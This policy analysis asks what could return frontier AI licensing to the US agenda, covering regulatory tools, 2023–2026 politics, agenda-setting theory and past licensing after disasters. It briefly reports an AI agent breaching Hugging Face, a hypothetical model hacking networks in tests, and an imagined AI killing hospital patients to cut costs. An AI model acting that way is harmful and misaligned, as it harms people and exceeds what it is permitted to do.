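# What could bring frontier AI licensing back to the US agenda

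## What frontier AI licensing is and where it stands in the United States

Frontier AI licensing is regulation that requires a company to get the government's permission before it trains or releases a very capable artificial intelligence model. Frontier models are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their time. Legislators usually identify them by the computing power used in training, or by how much the developer spends or earns. American law already requires a federal agency's approval before anyone can run a nuclear power plant or sell a new medicine.

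No US statute imposes a licensing rule on AI as of early December 2026. Licensing had well-known supporters in Washington in 2023, but the idea then stalled. It partly came back in 2026, though how far depends a good deal on what counts as licensing.

### Who acts first, and who has to prove what

Licensing differs from looser rules in whether the company or the government has to act before a release, and in who loses when the evidence is unclear.

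Under licensing, or prior approval, the law forbids an activity until a public authority permits it. The company must apply and satisfy the authority, so the model stays unreleased if officials doubt the evidence or take a long time to review it. Notification is milder, because the company must inform the government and perhaps wait, but may then proceed unless officials object. Inaction by the agency therefore doesn't block the release. Under a stop-order system, the company may lawfully release the model without asking, and the government or a court must find a danger before anyone can halt it.

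By November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had shared with members of Congress a draft bill that is a clear example of a stop order. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Earlier that year Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, spoke of an order that would reverse the burden of proof by letting models come out only "after they've been proven safe". He is quoted in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The order that the White House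 issued in June set up only a voluntary scheme.

All this matters more because tests often don't settle whether a model is dangerous. Nat Purser, whose institute favours compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful, in a story WPXI ran as *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*. If she is right, the rule for doubtful cases may decide a large share of all cases. Supporters of licensing can argue that the developer knows most about its own model and should therefore have to prove it safe. But nobody knows how to prove a general-purpose model safe for every use, and a standard that no applicant can meet amounts to a ban. So a workable licence needs a written standard first. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, made a related point about a 2023 Senate proposal, saying that the government has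 to define key elements of the technology before it can sensibly license the firms that develop it.

It is also unclear how a licence requirement would fit with the First Amendment, which protects computer code as speech. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* raised this doubt in 2023.

### The scale of tools, from disclosure to a ban

Licensing is one of the stronger tools for regulating frontier AI. Suppose a company, Larkfield, plans to release a model named Heron on a Tuesday. In Larkfield's own tests, Heron broke into several well-defended computer networks. The company has since added safeguards, and its engineers think they hold but can't be sure. The table lists the tools from weakest to strongest and gives Larkfield's position under each on Monday, the day before the release.

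| Tool | What Larkfield must have done by Monday | Tuesday, if officials have stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Published its safety framework and a summary of Heron's test results, the break-ins included | Heron goes out |
| Incident reporting | Nothing, unless a reportable incident has already happened | Heron goes out |
| Independent audit | Let an outside evaluator check its tests and safeguards | Heron goes out |
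| Notification with a waiting period | Sent the government a notice and waited, say, 30 days | Heron goes out |
| Stop order | Nothing, unless an order arrives | Heron goes out |
| Approval of each model | Applied, and received a yes for Heron itself | Heron stays in |
| Licence for the developer | Obtained a licence for the company, probably before training began | Heron goes out only if Larkfield holds a valid licence that covers it |
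| Ban | Nothing would help if Heron falls in the forbidden class | Heron stays in |

The dividing line falls between the stop order and the approval of each model, because only under the first does inaction by officials favour Larkfield. Suppose the Commerce Department looks at the break-ins and the new safeguards and cannot decide what to do. Heron still goes on sale if the department must issue a stop order to block it, but the same evidence keeps Heron off the market if each model needs approval first.

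The ranking is rough. A stop order demands less of Larkfield on the Monday than notification does, and it ranks higher only because officials can use it at any time, including after the release. A developer licence could be gentler than model-by-model approval for any single release, since a licensed Larkfield might release several models without asking again. It ranks as stricter because Larkfield could lose the licence, and its whole business with it. The standard officials apply can also matter more than the tool they use. An office that approved every application within a week would restrain Larkfield less than a Commerce Secretary who issued stop orders freely.

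The AI laws that US states have enacted are among the weaker forms of regulation. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require disclosure and incident reporting, and New York sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. According to CSIS, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from both bills before the final text, while Illinois kept one in S.B. 315.

Some bills in Congress would go further. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two House bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, that would let a cabinet secretary issue a stop order. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar combines the three strongest tools. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, it would require companies to get authorisation to develop qualifying models and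 approval before deploying each one. It would also ban superintelligence, roughly a system that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks.

### How licensing rose and stalled, 2023 to 2025

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave frontier AI licensing its best-known endorsement on May 16, 2023, when he proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license the most powerful systems (PBS, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2023). The law firm Pillsbury named senators of both parties who backed a federal AI agency at the hearing. In his written testimony, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman was less definite and asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" above a threshold of capability. Registration alone can mean little more than notification. The framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal, a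 Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced that September is similarly ambiguous. According to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, an independent body would run a licensing regime and could audit applicants, but companies' duty is to "register". Blumenthal hoped for a detailed proposal by the end of the year.

No licensing law followed. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed-door forums on AI, and his bipartisan group left most of the drafting to the committees, as National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away* noted. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, partly blamed the secrecy, while Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from talks. Hickok and Rotenberg had objected to the forums at the time,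 so they are hardly neutral. But the failed bills they list include bipartisan ones on deceptive election content, political advertising and personal data. This suggests that licensing failed more because Congress could not legislate on AI at all than because it rejected licensing.

In 2025 the executive branch turned against AI regulation. President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI oversight soon after returning to office, according to the Associated Press story *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, published by WFTV. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", and an order that December created a task force to challenge state AI laws. Congress discussed a ten-year moratorium on such laws but dropped it. California and New York enacted AI laws the same year, both much lighter than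 S.B. 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. CSIS sees a pattern in which modest state bills that mirror industry practice pass and the heaviest ones fail.

### Four senses of "return"

Someone who claims that licensing is back in Washington could mean any of four things:

1. Members of Congress introduce proposals for it.
2. It reaches the decision agenda, the few matters on which officials are about to act.
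3. A statute passes.
4. Officials control releases without a statute.

In December 2026 the first holds, since the Sanders–Casar bill has been in committee since September.

The second does not hold, although AI safety more broadly came close in the autumn. On September 14, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a power to block models, which would be a stop order rather than a licence. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled. On the same day, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked a separate safety bill that Senator Mark Warner had tried to pass by unanimous consent, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). The Democrats, who take over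 both chambers in January, promise to move quickly. But the leading proposals that the Associated Press listed in December, in a story carried by WPXI, do not include prior approval. They are safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, incident reporting and transparency rules, and some lawmakers also want a "kill switch".

No statute has passed, and Trump, who holds the veto, has repeatedly maintained that AI needs little regulation.

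The federal government exercises some control over frontier AI without a licensing statute. In June 2026 the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls the result "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme", a label that supports the advocacy group's case for a federal statute. Strictly, de facto licensing means that companies wait for official consent even though no law requires it. Interventions against two developers in one month look more like improvised stop orders, and they would become licensing only if developers routinely waited for consent.

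### Triggers, and the evidence about them

A trigger is an event or finding that could move licensing up the agenda. The four main candidates are a major incident; evidence of uplift (the added ability a model gives a person to do harm, above all in cyber or biological attacks); a claim that national security requires control over releases; and conditions that the Pentagon sets as a buyer. Something like each of these happened in 2026, which makes the question less speculative than it was in 2023. The triggers could have different results. For example, a contract condition can bind a supplier without a vote in Congress, but it does not apply to a developer that does not sell to the Pentagon.

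Political scientists have theories of why some crises produce laws and others fade. These theories help identify what to look for, such as a finished proposal ready when the issue gets attention. But they fit past cases more easily than they predict new ones, and they don't give dates or odds. The history of other American licensing regimes shows what Congress has done, both with and without disasters. There are few cases, though, and people remember disasters that led to a law much better than those that didn't.

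The record of 2026 is the most direct evidence because it concerns the same technology and officials, but it covers only one year under one president, with several triggers at once. For instance, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) recounts. The timing suggests a connection, but the sponsors may have already wanted such a bill and used the breach as an occasion to introduce it.

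Bill texts specify who must act first and who must prove what, but they don't show whether a bill will pass, and they change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Representative Lori Trahan, a co-author of the FRONTIER Act, was reworking the bill and might go ahead without her Republican partner.

Most Americans told AP-NORC pollsters in September that AI is developing too fast, but people can believe that and still prefer audits or a pause to a licensing office. Forecasts estimate how likely an outcome is, and the estimate depends on how the question is worded. A forecaster who expects officials to hold back more models in 2027 may also expect no licensing statute.

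## Theories of how a crisis changes regulation

Many people believe that governments regulate a dangerous technology only after it has hurt someone. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin call this belief the "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event rouses the public and the outcry pushes elected officials to act. They observed that scholars often repeat the claim but rarely test it.

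*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) lists mining accidents, railroad accidents and cholera among the disasters that led to new rules in the nineteenth century alone. But a list of disasters that led to rules can't show how often disasters have that effect, or why the rules sometimes require a licence but are more often weaker.

### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon studied why Washington takes up some issues and ignores others that look just as serious. In the late 1970s he conducted 247 interviews with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers who worked on health and transport. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three largely independent streams of activity.

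In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government ought to fix. They may learn of it from statistics, from complaints about an existing programme, or from a sudden event. Many bad conditions never get this far, because nobody thinks officials could or should do anything about them.

The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists in agencies, universities, think tanks and congressional offices draft, criticise and recombine, often for years. Those that survive tend to be workable, affordable and acceptable to the politicians who would have to vote for them. The political stream includes elections, changes of administration, the national mood and pressure from organised groups.

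A policy window opens when a problem suddenly becomes pressing or when the politics shift, such as after an election. Kingdon uses the term "policy entrepreneur" for someone who has already invested time and reputation in a proposal and then presents it as the answer to a current problem. If the three streams of problems, policies and politics join, the issue has a good chance of reaching the decision agenda. Otherwise the window closes, because officials feel they have done enough, the event drops out of the news, or the people in office change.

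The proposal has to exist beforehand because drafting a law and building support for it usually take longer than the window stays open. Congress was already working on the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the American accounting law of 2002, when the telecoms company WorldCom disclosed a huge accounting fraud on June 25. The House had passed one bill in April, and a Senate committee had approved another a week before the disclosure. President George W. Bush signed the law on July 30, only five weeks after the disclosure.

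A crisis therefore favours whichever proposal is ready, even if another fits the crisis better. Supporters of AI licensing had only an outline in 2023 and now have the Sanders–Casar bill, but supporters of stop orders also have bills, and those are easier for a hesitant legislator to accept.

Kingdon's model has a weakness for forecasting because, after a reform fails, an analyst can always say that one of the streams wasn't ready. The model is testable only if someone records the state of each stream before the event.

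### What Birkland found when he compared disasters

Thomas Birkland systematically examined one part of Kingdon's account, the sudden event. He defines a focusing event as sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or suggestive of greater harm to come. The damage falls on a particular place or group, and the public and officials learn of it at almost the same time, so industry and government have no time to prepare their version of the story.

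In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His main evidence was congressional testimony, which he analysed for what witnesses talked about, whether they referred to a particular disaster, and whether they approved of existing policy. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on the book list the factors in his model of attention as media coverage, deaths and damage, the scope of the disaster, the number of voices that mobilise around it, and the tone of witnesses towards current policy.

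The model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes. Witnesses who discussed a specific earthquake talked mainly about disaster relief, while those with no specific earthquake in mind discussed the federal programme for reducing earthquake hazards. Hurricane witnesses talked mainly about relief whether or not they were discussing a specific hurricane. The difference is probably due to who testifies. Seismologists and engineers form an organised community with a research programme to defend and building standards to promote, and they can use each earthquake to press for both. Hurricanes had no comparable group, so the discussion rarely went beyond who should pay for the damage.

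Organised groups take opposing sides over oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events change the dominant issues in their field, and that groups then fight to expand or contain the issue. After a spill, environmental groups blame the whole industry, while the industry blames one captain. Visible damage, such as oil on a beach, helps the environmental groups because it is hard to dispute. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, by contrast, released little radiation, and each side could read the accident as proof of what it already believed.

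Birkland's measure captures attention, which falls well short of a statute. In a later book, *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), he set a stricter test for learning, which required participants to debate the causes of an event before they changed the policy. By that standard, a legislature can pass a law after a disaster without learning from it. A field is more likely to learn if it has people who study causes between disasters.

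AI policy has such people, but they disagree with one another, so it resembles oil and nuclear power more than earthquakes. It differs from all four hazards because a developer may discover a breach in its own systems before anyone else does. Unlike the owner of a leaking tanker, the developer can then investigate and prepare an account before the public hears of it.

### Long stability and sudden change

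Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones put less weight on the event itself. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they argued that policy usually changes little for years and then shifts abruptly, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. Policy stays stable because a small set of institutions controls the subject and most outsiders accept a favourable image of it. Change comes when critics damage that image and take the dispute to a new venue, such as a different committee, a court or a state government. Each success attracts more critics, which makes further change more likely.

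American nuclear power is one of their main cases. In the 1950s, a single commission both promoted and regulated the industry, overseen by a single, friendly joint committee of Congress. Press coverage turned against the industry from the late 1960s, and opponents found allies in courts, state governments and other committees. By the time of the Three Mile Island accident, Congress had broken up the commission and abolished the joint committee, and utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors, so the accident did not cause these changes.

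If licensing passed in 2027 soon after an incident, people would credit the incident, though the change might have begun earlier, when state legislatures and new congressional committees took up the subject. Baumgartner and Jones therefore give a reason to watch where officials are discussing frontier AI, as well as recent incidents.

### Why similar crises lead to different rules

In *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) ask how crises change regulation, not whether they do. The chapter closes *Policy Shock*, a book on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. They accept that crises and regulatory change often occur without each other. Mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have produced no significant regulatory change, and Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990 without a preceding crisis. Because they picked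 cases in which some change typically did follow, their ten case studies can help explain which rule a crisis produces, but not how likely it is to produce one.

Regulatory responses to crises vary widely. *Policy Shock* (2017) covers measures that merely disguise inaction, stronger incentives, transparency requirements, reorganised agencies and tighter standards. *Introduction* (2017), by the same authors, describes the usual sequence. People first have to agree that a crisis has occurred. Agencies, legislative committees, think tanks and often an official commission then look for causes, ask whether better policy would have prevented the harm, and argue about remedies. Two similar accidents can lead to different responses if any of these steps goes differently.

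After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act within 17 months and required double hulls on tankers. The Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010 killed eleven workers and spilled nearly five million barrels of oil, many times as much as the Exxon Valdez, but Congress passed no comparable safety law. Instead, the Interior Department reorganised its own drilling regulator. By 1989, Congress had been considering bills on tanker spills for years. In 2010, the department already had the authority to act alone, which probably took some pressure off Congress. The same could happen with AI if a president can hold back a dangerous model informally, since legislators would have one less reason to pass a statute.

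*Policy Shock* also proposes standing bodies of experts to investigate the causes of crises and recommend policy, so that governments learn more from them. Because these bodies would already exist when an accident happens, they could start investigating at once, and they would have less reason than the company or the regulator to protect a reputation.

### Carpenter on why a state would want a veto

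None of this explains why a government would choose prior approval over a weaker tool. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has developed the fullest account of that choice, mostly from the history of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review in Reason of his book *Reputation and Power* (2010), identifies the ability to keep new drugs off the market as the agency's most important power. Carpenter uses "approval regulation" to mean prior approval based on a required minimum of testing.

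The obvious alternative to a veto is liability, which lets companies sell what they like and victims sue. Carpenter's work suggests two advantages of a veto. First, a credible veto raises confidence in every product that passes, which is why some companies have reason to want one. This matters when buyers can't judge a product even after using it. A patient who recovers may not know whether the drug helped, so worthless drugs can survive on the market and buyers may come to distrust good ones. Second, a company is more likely to pay for large, expensive trials if it can't sell without them, while lawsuits also produce evidence but only after someone has been hurt.

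In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell gave further reasons to regulate before harm occurs instead of relying on liability. Liability is a weak deterrent when the harm could exceed everything the company owns, or when victims can't trace the harm to its source. It may work better when harms are small, frequent and easy to trace, since courts can judge what happened and companies don't have to hold back useful products.

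This reasoning applies only partly to frontier AI. Suppose a hospital buys Heron, the imaginary model from the table of regulatory tools, to summarise patients' notes. The hospital can judge the summaries fairly well. It can't judge whether Heron would help a stranger attack a power grid, but it has little commercial reason to care. So the argument about buyers' confidence is weaker for AI than for drugs. The arguments about evidence, damages too large to pay and harm that can't be traced are stronger, at least for cyber and biological attacks.

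A veto is also hard for an agency to use well. In Carpenter's models, the regulator must decide repeatedly whether to approve now or wait for more information. Approving a dangerous product is a visible mistake that is hard to undo, while most of the people harmed by the delay of a good one never find out. The agency therefore leans towards delay unless organised groups, such as patients, put enough pressure on it to approve sooner. To resist pressure from both directions, it needs expert staff, a standard for the tests, the power to require more tests, and a reputation for competence that companies and politicians are reluctant to challenge.

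Carpenter himself has doubts about applying the model to AI. *An FDA for AI?* (2024), which he wrote with Carson Ezell, points out that the regulated product is hard to define, that nobody can list the possible harms with confidence, and that many actors develop and adapt a single AI model. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable and urges governments to consider approval regulation seriously. But it makes three recommendations that it treats as urgent and four more that governments should pursue before they apply such regulation to frontier models. Both works imply that a legislature acting in a hurry would create a veto before anyone knew how to use it.

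The closest thing the US has to an AI regulator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. It has no statutory power to block a release. So if Carpenter is right, a crisis soon should produce either something weaker than licensing or a licensing office that is slow and improvises its standards.

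### Would an AI warning shot bring strong rules?

People who worry about advanced AI often speak of a "warning shot", meaning an incident frightening enough to alert the world but short of a catastrophe. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a moderate case that one would help. It argues that governments find it hard to justify rules against a danger nobody has seen. After an incident, they can respond to a demonstrated failure, and pauses, restrictions on deployment and mandatory oversight become possible to discuss. *We might get lucky with AGI warning shots. Let's be ready* goes further and expresses hope for decisive action within weeks if an AI system badly frightens American and Chinese officials.

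*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many industries, including the drug industry, introduced rigorous outside oversight only after serious incidents. Aviation fits this pattern less well. By the paper's account, industry leaders championed the federal law of 1926 because they believed safety standards would help them sell flights.

Elmore, who supports strict regulation and founded PauseAI US to campaign for a halt to frontier development, attacks the idea in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients to minimise costs and suffering. One hospital reports a power cut and another a faulty firmware update, lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients, and much of the public has moved on by the time investigators find the cause. In her view, an event works as a warning only if people already know what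 it would mean, can recognise it quickly, and have an appropriate next step in mind. Her requirements overlap heavily with Kingdon's, since both need someone to have defined the problem and prepared the proposal in advance.

Her hospital case is persuasive when harms are scattered and their cause is hidden. It is less persuasive when a developer admits what its system did, as OpenAI did about the Hugging Face breach in July. Disagreement over how much the incident matters is then a bigger danger than misattribution. *Warning shots*, another forum post, argues that a degraded information environment has made societies worse at noticing such warnings. That may be true, but the same problem would affect every political issue, and legislatures still pass laws.

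Blame could also fall on one company. Rivals could then say that their own controls are better, and officials could punish the offender and leave the industry alone. Birkland's work on containment suggests that this is a realistic danger, but it isn't inevitable. After the Exxon Valdez spill, public anger centred on Exxon and the ship's captain, and the Oil Pollution Act even barred tankers with a record like the Exxon Valdez's from the Alaskan sound where it had run aground. But the act's double-hull requirement applied to the wider tanker fleet. Blame seems to spread to an industry if people believe that competitors run the same risk, and similar incidents at other developers would encourage that belief.

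Public attention also fades after a crisis. In 1972, Anthony Downs described how people become alarmed, then realize what the remedy would require, and then grow bored. But a congressional committee can keep working on a problem after the public loses interest. Congress passed the Dodd–Frank financial reforms 22 months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, long after the panic had ended. The president and congressional leaders supported those reforms throughout. Fading attention is a much more serious obstacle for a proposal without such sponsors, and AI licensing has none now.

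A crisis may also prompt a response that doesn't address its cause. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* argues that even a large and fairly clear shock might bring a minimal or unserious response, or one that backfires. History supports this objection best, since Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs bring the solution they already have. Licensing could still return, though, because Congress could adopt it for the wrong reasons. For example, if a model did damage while its developer was still testing it, a law requiring approval only before public release would look like an answer, but the approval would have come too late to prevent the damage.

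In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) argued that governments had not stopped gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, even after COVID-19 killed tens of millions of people. He therefore saw little hope for AI, where the risky activity has far more funding. Commenters replied that governments had acted strongly after the September 11 attacks and had dealt with the Y2K computer bug before it did serious harm. One added that campaigners normally expect major legislation to take six to ten years.

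Later events have weakened his example. In May 2025, five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. His supporters had made the research a political cause. So the pandemic did have an effect, but it came late and depended on the political stream. The order also required no vote in Congress, and the next president can reverse it.

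### Predictions for the four triggers

These theories predict different effects for each trigger. A major incident fits Birkland's definition best, so it should raise attention quickly, though the existing stock of bills limits how Congress can respond. Evidence of uplift is closer to one of Kingdon's statistics. It has no victims and appears in technical reports, so specialists should respond to it more than voters do. A national security claim moves the issue to a venue where the president can act alone. Procurement can proceed without a policy window because it doesn't require a vote.

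The predictions in the table are inferences from the theories, and none of the theorists made them. Much of what happened in 2026 was already known when the predictions were written, so a match with that year's events is weaker evidence for a theory than a match with what the new Congress does in 2027 and 2028.

| Trigger | Prediction | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Major incident | Hearings or new bills follow within three months. Congress passes prior approval only if a full text existed before the incident and the president accepts it. | A widely noticed incident brings neither hearings nor bills, or Congress enacts licensing from a text first written afterwards or over a veto. |
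| Evidence of uplift | Agencies and developers agree to more testing or notification. No congressional committee approves a licensing bill on this evidence alone. | A committee approves a licensing bill mainly because of test results, with no harmful incident behind it. |
| National security claim | The executive restricts named models within weeks and publishes no general standard. The restrictions end by negotiation. | The restrictions become a standing approval rule for every developer above a published threshold. |
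| Procurement conditions | Suppliers accept or fight the terms. Developers that don't sell to the Pentagon release models as before. | A developer with no defense business holds back a model to meet the terms, or Congress extends them to the whole industry. |

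## Disasters that led to US licensing

Congress has required a licence, or something close to one, after several disasters. The eight laws below cover steamboats, vaccines and serums, radio, drugs, medical devices and dangerous pathogens. They can show what kind of rule a disaster tends to produce and what else was in place at the time, but not how often disasters lead to licensing.

### Contaminated antitoxin, 1901–1902

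In the autumn of 1901, thirteen children in St. Louis died of tetanus after receiving diphtheria antitoxin. The city's health board made the antitoxin from horse blood, and one of its horses had caught tetanus. Investigators concluded that two officials had released some of that horse's serum when they should have destroyed all of it. Nine children in New Jersey died soon afterwards from contaminated smallpox vaccine. Local establishments made these products with no central or uniform controls, according to FDA's *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products*.

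No federal bill on the subject seems to have been pending when the St. Louis deaths occurred. The Medical Society of the District of Columbia proposed one afterward, with help from the Hygienic Laboratory, a small federal research laboratory. President Theodore Roosevelt signed it on July 1, 1902, about eight months after the deaths, and the signing attracted almost no publicity.

The Biologics Control Act was nevertheless strict. Any establishment that made or sold vaccines, serums or antitoxins across state lines needed a licence and had to renew it every year, according to *1902 Biologics Control Act* by USP, the body that publishes American drug standards. The Hygienic Laboratory enforced the law.

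The larger commercial makers generally supported it. Licensing could restore parents' trust in a product they had begun to fear, and it would burden small producers and city health boards more than the large firms they competed with. Of the cases here, this one best fits Carpenter's argument that a veto raises confidence in the products that pass it. The industry was also small, so Congress risked offending few firms.

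### Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937–1938

The drug sulfanilamide was effective against streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee decided to sell it as a liquid. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the company's chief chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but did not test its safety, although published studies had already linked the solvent to kidney damage. It then sent out 633 shipments.

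Accounts of the death toll differ. Cavers's *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, written a few months after the act passed, puts it at 73 or more and perhaps over 90. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* gives 105, and The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* divides the same total into 71 adults and 34 children. An FDA slide presentation gives 107 deaths, "most of them children", which conflicts with The Scientist's breakdown. The total to use is probably 105.

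The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to the search and recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons, so less than six gallons had caused all the deaths. The agency could seize the drug only because of its name. Selling a poisonous, untested medicine was legal, but the word "elixir" falsely implied that the product contained alcohol, which made it misbranded. Ballentine notes that if Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA could not have charged the company with any violation. The company's owner denied any responsibility and said it had made no manufacturing error.

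By then, Congress had been considering a new drug law for more than four years. Senator Royal Copeland introduced the first bill in June 1933, after journalists and consumer groups helped to push what FDA's *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* calls "a reluctant Congress". The bill did not include licensing. Cavers, a law professor who helped to draft it, thought a licensing system would greatly increase protection if it were feasible, but he judged it politically impracticable and doubted that anyone could yet solve the scientific and administrative problems. He conceded that the elixir disaster might well have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier bills.

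The deaths led Congress to add a new drug safety provision to an existing bill. Late in 1937 Copeland introduced a separate measure that would have required prior approval for any drug "not generally recognized as safe". Nobody could have shipped such a drug across state lines unless its packer held an official notice that the government had found it "not unsafe". The Senate passed the measure without debate in May 1938. The House preferred a fuller text by Representative Virgil Chapman and put it into the main bill, which President Franklin Roosevelt signed on June 25, 1938, about eight months after the deaths became known.

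The final version was milder than Copeland's. Under section 505 of the act, a company had to file an application with full reports of its safety tests, the drug's composition, its manufacturing methods and its proposed label (Farm-to-Consumer Legal Defense Fund, 2018). The application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless the Secretary of Agriculture postponed or refused it. He could postpone the date by written notice to no later than 180 days after filing. To refuse the application, he had to offer the company a hearing and issue an order before the application took effect.

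The official had to refuse a drug if the tests were inadequate or if he had too little information to tell whether it was safe. If he did not act in time, the company could sell it. On the scale of tools from disclosure to a ban, this is notification with a waiting period, backed by an unusually strong power to object.

Drug companies had fought hard over other parts of the bill. They wanted to limit the FDA's power to seize the same product in many places at once, and many wanted the Federal Trade Commission, which they found easier to deal with, to keep control of advertising. Cavers describes no comparable fight over the new-drug clause. One likely reason is that the clause spared familiar remedies already on sale. Hoge claimed in *An Appraisal of the New Drug and Cosmetic Legislation* that a large part of the industry had foreseen the law's practical value. He was counsel to the Proprietary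 Association, the trade body of the leading makers of branded medicines, and had written a rival bill, so his account is probably too generous to his clients.

### What the elixir deaths changed

Carpenter and Sin's *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* uses the 1938 Act to examine the belief that tragedies produce regulation. They present that belief as an alternative to capture theory, which holds that regulation comes to serve the firms it regulates. Their sources include Copeland's papers and the records of the FDA, the American Medical Association and the congressional committees.

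A tragedy's effect on a law is usually hard to measure because nobody knows what the law would have looked like without it. It is easier here because dated bills survive from before and after the deaths. They suggest that the deaths clearly changed the law's contents and probably sped up its passage. It is much less certain whether the deaths were needed for any law to pass. Cavers thought there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass, while Ballentine writes that the bill had stalled and that the deaths hastened it. Both could be right, because the House had let the Senate's bill sit through two sessions in 1937.

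By Cavers' account, the bill never attracted wide public attention. The New York Times seems to have put it on the front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the act passed, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA asking what had become of the bill. Cavers mainly blamed the press, which feared losing advertising revenue. He had worked on the bill and called himself a biased judge, but these details are hard to reconcile with the usual story that public outcry forces politicians to act.

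The industry kept resisting after the deaths. In January 1938, three months after the recall, the House voted to keep drug advertising under the Federal Trade Commission. In June it passed the main bill with a provision for court review, which apple growers wanted because they feared strict limits on pesticide residues. Secretary of Agriculture Henry Wallace had warned that the old law would be better than a new one with that provision. A conference committee softened the provision before the bill became law.

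Officials also did much to shape the lesson people drew. Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA, was already pressing for a stronger law. Ballentine quotes him calling the misbranding charge "technical and trivial" and arguing that only a new statute could prevent more such deaths. He also listed earlier cases of death and blindness from other drugs, which made the elixir look like one of a series. Without that argument, Congress could have treated the affair as one careless company's mistake.

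This history complicates the prediction that Congress will pass prior approval only if a full text existed before the incident. In 1938 a suitable bill already existed, but the decisive clause was added after the incident. The prediction still holds only because that clause fell short of requiring prior approval. After a frontier AI disaster, Congress could likewise add a licensing clause to a pending bill on incident reporting or audits.

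### Thalidomide, 1961–1962

Thalidomide was a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea. It caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, and many affected babies died, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Nearly all of the harm occurred outside the United States. *Celebrating a Public Health Milestone*, which Hamburg wrote as FDA commissioner, credits this to the vigilance of Frances Kelsey, the agency's reviewer. The manufacturer applied to the FDA in September 1960, and Kelsey repeatedly found the application incomplete. Each new submission restarted the sixty-day review period, so the drug never went on general sale in the country.

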